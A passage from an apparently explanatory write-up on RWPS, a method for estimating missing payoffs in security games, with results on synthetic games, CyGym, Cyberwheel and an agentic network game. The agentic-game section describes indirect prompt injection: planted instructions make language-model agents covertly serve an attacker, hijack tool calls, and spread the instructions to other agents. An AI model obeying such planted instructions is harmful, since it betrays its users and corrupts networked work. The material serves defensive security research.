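The hidden-quality game also suits RWPS unusually well, because each payoff is a row factor multiplied by a column factor, as the simple model in step 2 assumes. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers, RWPS scored 0.060 and minimum-regret-first search scored 0.053, a tie given the spread between runs.

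Predicting the missing entries accounts for 62% of the improvement over random sampling in both games, and the score accounts for the other 38%. With entries still chosen at random, predicting the missing ones cut exploitability from 0.113 to 0.058 in the hidden-quality game and from 0.293 to 0.162 in Blotto. Adding the score cut it further, to 0.024 and 0.082.

### CyGym and a network of language-model agents

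The tests on security simulators are much smaller. In CyGym, each player has six policies, and every method starts with the payoffs for five of each player's policies, leaving 11 entries to evaluate. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after evaluating one, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the 11. A version of RWPS that chose entries at random did about as well as the full method, so nearly all of the gain here came from the predictions.

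For the second test, Lanier and colleagues built the Agentic Network Security Game, which extends CyGym to networks of language-model agents. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a document, so that the agent pursues the attacker's goals. The agent still finishes its legitimate task, which makes the attack hard to notice. The attacker can instead redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but blocks the legitimate output and is easier to detect. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to agents that read its output.

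The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut it off from the network. An audit returns only a noisy signal, and a reset erases the agent's context. The attacker doesn't see resets and has to probe agents to find out which are still subverted. The game is general-sum because the attacker's value for a subverted goal may differ from the defender's loss from the corrupted work. The model greatly simplifies the agents, describing each mainly by whether it is benign or malicious and how old its context is.

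Each player had seven policies in this test, and 13 entries of the payoff table were missing. RWPS again reached its lowest exploitability after filling in one entry. The version without the score needed four, and after one, two and three entries its exploitability was about 21,100, 18,800 and 15,700 in the game's raw payoff units. A method that filled in no entries stayed at 197,000. The neural networks predicted the missing entries worse than a plain average did, so every version of RWPS used the simple row-and-column model.

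In a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the methods for choosing which payoff entries to simulate showed no difference in performance. Payoffs there varied less between pairs of policies than between episodes, so there was little difference between pairs for any method to detect.

### Attackers outside the pools

The word "exploitability" covers different sets of deviations in these experiments:

| Result | Deviations it covers |
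|---|---|
| Synthetic games, growing pools | All 21 policies per player, which is the whole game |
| CyGym and Cyberwheel | The six policies in each player's pool |
| Agentic Network Security Game | The seven policies in each player's pool |
| The certificate | Every policy in the payoff table, simulated or not |

The certificate's 48 reported runs are all on synthetic games, where the table contains the whole game. In a network simulator it would cover only the pools. For the attacker, the gain from deviating in the full game splits into two parts:

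$$\max_{a} U_A(p,a) - U_A(p,q) \;=\; \Big[\max_{a} U_A(p,a) - \max_{a \in P_A} U_A(p,a)\Big] + \Big[\max_{a \in P_A} U_A(p,a) - U_A(p,q)\Big]$$

Here $P_A$ is the attacker's pool. The certificate bounds the second bracket but not the first, which is how much better an attacker outside the pool could do.

In the three-gate game, with only gates 1 and 2 in the pools and a perfect payoff table, the first bracket is 0.78 and the second is 0. More accurate payoffs also would not have revealed the attack that broke the round-20 defence of Palmer and colleagues in CAGE 2, because that attack was not in the table.

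Lanier and colleagues conclude that an analyst can state how exploitable a defence is without simulating the full game. That is true if "the full game" means the full payoff table, but the result describes exploitability in the simulator, which, as Wellman and colleagues point out, may only approximate the real situation.

Filling in the payoff table with fewer simulator steps can still help with outside attackers, because the saved steps can be used to train more attackers. If RWPS saved two thirds of the 30 million steps that the CAGE 2 table would need in round 100, as it did on the synthetic games, the remaining 20 million steps would be enough to train four more attackers from random weights for 5 million steps each.
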